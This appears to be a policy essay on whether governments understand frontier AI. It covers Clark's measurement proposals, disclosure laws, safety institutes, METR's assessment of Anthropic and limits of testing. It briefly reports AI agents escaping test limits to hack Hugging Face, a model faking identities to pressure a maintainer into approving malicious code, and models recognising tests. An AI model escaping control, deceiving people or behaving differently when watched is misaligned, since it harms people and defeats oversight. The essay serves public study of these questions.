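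Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after a standard example in game theory. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented. A's result comes first, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, though both would get 3 by slowing. This happens even if both fully understand the payoffs.

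Learning more about the danger can change the game, though. Suppose both laboratories discover that if either one races, each will end up 2 points worse off than they had thought. If B slows, A now gets only 2 by racing, so it prefers to slow as well and get 3. But if B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by slowing, so it still races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each laboratory is willing to slow down only if it is confident that the other will.

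Clark's original argument is about officials who don't know what AI can do. In the first version of the game, more of this knowledge changes nothing. In the second version, it makes an agreement possible, but the laboratories then need a different kind of information, such as proof that a rival has stopped a training run. Benchmark scores can't provide that proof. "Pacing the Frontier" largely asks for ways to get this kind of information.

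A government could solve the problem among its own companies by making them all slow down together. But governments are also in the race. Axios reports that American policymakers, like the laboratories, fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. An official can therefore believe everything Clark says about the technology and still oppose a slowdown.

In Oxford in May, Clark said that much of the world seemed to be in denial, but by October he was saying much less about this. At the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok, he compared AI to Formula 1 racing at night, perhaps without brakes, and complained that his children's toys face more regulation than the AI he works on. But he also said that "the world is now taking this seriously" and that companies could not be the only ones making the decisions (Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank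 meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). The next day, in a lecture he printed in his newsletter, he told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that many of them already knew AI was changing national security and the world economy, and were tracking it as one of many "destabilizing" forces (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*). He still thought they should expect far more change than they did.

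Clark blamed the lack of rules on political opposition as well as ignorance. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026), he said Trump was against regulating AI and China was not. Trump's administration has called on the industry to police itself, even though its security agencies had been hearing from the laboratories for months. A president who has access to those reports and still opposes regulation may be weighing the risk against growth, or against competition with China. More information could change his mind only if it was relevant to that choice.

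## Measurement, evaluation and disclosure as the remedy

Information helps a government only if it bears on a decision someone there has to make. In their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark therefore start with what government departments need to know and then look for a way to measure it. The table lists the main things they wanted governments to measure.

| What to measure | Example | What a government could do with the result |
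|---|---|---|
| AI systems already in use | Error rates of facial recognition for different groups | Find products that break the rules |
| Progress in research | Benchmark scores in computer vision | Check for bias before products reach the market |
| Maturity of AI in a chosen field | AI for medical diagnosis | Open up health data or hold a competition to speed up progress |
| Inputs to AI development | Computing power that companies use for training | See early who is likely to build the most capable systems |

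Where researchers had no good measure, as in robotics, governments would help create one. Amazon ran a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items and stow them on shelves, then dropped it, apparently because progress had disappointed the company. A government would have reason to continue such a contest, because slow progress is also worth knowing about.

Whittlestone and Clark use "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty. When a government repeats a measurement to track changes over time, it becomes monitoring. A government that monitors several things can also compare them. For example, if AI for attacking computers is improving faster than AI for defending them, the government can put more money into defence.

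They wanted governments to do the central work themselves, partly because this would train officials who could then advise their colleagues. Universities and companies could take on specialised jobs, but governments would set the questions and keep the main datasets.

They also warned that the plan could fail if a government paid for a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and whose results informed no decisions. To avoid this, they advised starting with small pilot projects, each for officials who had already said what they needed.

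### Facial recognition, from one audit to continuous testing

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that classifies people's gender from photographs. The worst system misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. IBM updated its software in response. The audit drew on earlier work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Whittlestone and Clark took this as a sign that public spending on measurement has benefits elsewhere. But the audit was done only once, and nobody was required to repeat it.

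NIST's much larger test in 2019 also found large differences between groups. But it tested whether software could match photographs of the same person, a different task from guessing gender, so nobody could compare the two results to tell whether the industry had improved.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed continuous testing as the next step. Suppose a vendor's facial recognition software wrongly matches one person in 10,000 from some group in January. Retraining in March raises the rate to one in 1,000, and the vendor fixes the fault in November. An auditor who visits every January would miss the fault, but a regulator who runs the same test on every new version would find it in March. Whittlestone and Clark would use existing sets of photographs so that governments didn't have to collect more. The regulator would still need to keep some of the photographs secret, because vendors can tune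 their software to a test they have seen.

### From public data to mandatory testing

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' information. Governments would examine what an ordinary customer could buy. This works for facial recognition, where the product on sale is the one that worries people, but less well for frontier models, which their developers may use internally for months before release.

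Anthropic later urged Congress, in *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (April 2023), to give NIST another $15 million for work on measuring AI. In March 2024 it called for third-party testing, in which a body other than the developer evaluates a model. It then backed transparency laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

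These are the company's positions. Clark was its head of policy in this period and presumably helped shape them, but he argues for somewhat different things under his own name. In the 2021 paper he calls on governments to measure AI, and in an October 2025 essay he calls on the public to demand disclosure. He does not ask for a power to block a model in either.

Amodei asked for that power in June 2026. He wrote that transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs "are not enough". He explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but couldn't say what form they would take, so a detailed law might have burdened companies and still missed the danger. Disclosure was meant to supply the evidence for a better law later. By June he thought that evidence had arrived, above all with Mythos Preview. He wanted government to treat frontier models like aircraft.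 Developers would have to put them through technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed.

This makes measurement errors more serious. A bad result gives officials a reason to look closer under the 2021 proposal, but under Amodei's it can keep a product off the market, and a mistaken pass gives a dangerous model official approval.

### What governments have built

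Britain created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 from a taskforce that started with £100 million, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By then it had more than 100 technical staff. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and started with about $10 million. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release. The British institute also tests leading models before deployment, according to a minister's answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Both bodies have the privileged access that Whittlestone and Clark said governments wouldn't need.

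In Britain that access depends on the companies' goodwill. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee (2026), wrote to the AI minister in September to ask what reporting requirements cover such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough.

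The US government has moved further without waiting for a statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, a licensing regime.

Congress has been slower. In July, two Republican representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act with a Democratic cosponsor. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

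By 4 December three serious proposals were before Congress, and none had become law. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. A revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

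### What an outside evaluator can learn

The fullest outside access so far went to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

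METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

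A government that followed the 2021 proposal could easily have missed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The general acceleration becomes visible only when internal models are included. Monitoring computing power wouldn't have revealed it either, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

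Outside evaluators can also check what a company says about itself. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and said it was plausible that the true figure was above 2, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR, which had read both versions, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

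Readers of the November assessment have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR could at least say that there were redactions and that its findings depended on the redacted material.

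"Third-party testing" can mean much less than this. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

British legislators have since tried to see the evidence from the November assessment. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report, because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by 11 December and saying that Anthropic's reasoning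 added to concern that companies were putting competition before public safety.

Byrne's request shows that whether to publish the redacted details and whether to show them privately to a committee are separate questions. Publishing them might well help rivals, which is a commercial reason to withhold them and, if faster AI development is dangerous, a safety reason too. Showing them privately carries much less of that risk, though documents can leak. If Anthropic wants legislators to understand AI, it needs a better reason to withhold the details from them than from the public.

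### Can the tests be trusted?

Even with full access, an evaluator may be measuring the wrong thing. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a human. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

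Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1. The model then completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks, because 1/(1 + 4/16) is 0.8. An official might hear that this model can do two days' work or half a day's, and both would be correct, the first at 50 percent reliability and the second at 80 percent. The strongest models are the hardest to measure, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

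The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, unlike most jobs. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work showed how far a model with excellent benchmark scores can still fall short of an employee. Tests like Epoch's and the Remote Labor Index partly address this, but people have to grade them, which makes them slow and expensive to repeat.

A harder problem is that models sometimes recognise a test. In 2026 the UK institute ran a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 made fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, as Bot Mutiny reported. The institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, according to its October report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether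 the newer models behave better or are better at noticing tests.

This is worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model can hide a skill, but it can't demonstrate one it lacks unless it has memorised the answers. A high score on a hacking test is therefore good evidence of danger, while a low score or a refusal is weaker evidence of safety. A regulator can reasonably use tests to raise an alarm, but it should be more careful about using them to certify a model as safe, which Amodei's aircraft model requires.

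Whittlestone and Clark wanted research on how people use AI systems as well, because they did not expect measures alone to reveal AI's effects on society. Researchers would use poor results to decide what to investigate. That is a sensible use of an imperfect test, though it takes time.

### Is disclosure too slow?

California's governor signed SB 53 nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. If a state needs three years to require disclosure, and then has to study the disclosures before writing stronger rules, those rules will apply to models far more advanced than the ones that prompted them. Amodei worried in June that even the latest government actions were at least a year behind.

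Clark defends the focus on transparency by saying that it felt like all that was possible, and that a detailed law would have been premature. The record partly supports him, since California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. But the legislature had passed it, and Anthropic had asked for weaker enforcement before deciding that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. So the laws that were possible depended partly on what companies like Anthropic were willing to support.

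It is also unclear whether disclosure laws produced the evidence that changed Amodei's mind. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview voluntarily that April. The laws may still be useful when a company would rather stay quiet.

Legislators could shorten the wait by passing the stronger rules now, to take effect when a model crosses a stated threshold. Someone other than the developer would need to decide when a model has crossed it, since METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over whether the July models crossed one.

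### Does Anthropic gain from the remedy?

Clark's October 2025 essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, is based on a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley. He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, we turn on the light and find a "real and mysterious creature", while some people spend heavily to persuade us that it is only a tool.

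David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in response of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a regulated firm shapes the rules to its own advantage. Sacks argued that the company was prompting state laws that hurt start-ups. A firm with lawyers and safety staff can comply with rules that would put a small rival out of business, and a frightening account of AI makes such rules easier to pass.

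Clark's essay uses fear to persuade. He tells listeners that they are "guaranteed to lose" if they don't believe the creature is real, which leaves little room for an informed person to disagree. But his policy advice is milder than his imagery. He wants AI developers to spend less time pressing their own views of the danger and more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and the public. He thinks people should then demand the information that matters to them. If they are anxious about jobs, he says, "Force us to share economic data." He wants the disclosure rules in place before a crisis arrives.

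He also says that "generally, people know what's going on". This seems inconsistent with the essay's opening, where he says many people "desperately want to believe" that the creature is only a pile of clothes, and with his Oxford lecture of May 2026, in which he said that much of the world seemed to be in denial. Still, the essay gives disclosure a different purpose from the one in the 2021 paper. Officials decide what to measure in the paper, but in the essay the choice depends on what the public is worried about, which would make it harder for a company to disclose only flattering numbers.

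Sacks's charge fits SB 53 poorly, because the law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Anthropic has to comply and start-ups mostly don't. There is better evidence for a different criticism. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Sacks and Hashim both accuse Anthropic of putting its business first, though Sacks thinks it wants too much regulation and Hashim thinks it wants too little. Hashim's criticism is easier to check, because anyone can compare the draft with what Amodei proposed in June.

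Commercial influence can also work through hiring, because few people understand frontier AI well enough to evaluate it and AI companies want to hire them too. METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Onwurah objected in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency.

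Whittlestone and Clark warned that if governments didn't act, the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served "narrow commercial interests rather than broad, civic interests". Clark now runs the Anthropic Institute, which is close to what he warned about. It began with about 30 people from three of Anthropic's research teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

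The institute clearly fits the first half of the prediction, since a developer pays for it. It is harder to judge whether it serves narrow commercial interests, because any bias would show mostly in what it left out. METR had a right to tell readers that Anthropic had cut its evidence. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it would do little to help an institute researcher whose managers shelved an awkward finding about jobs.
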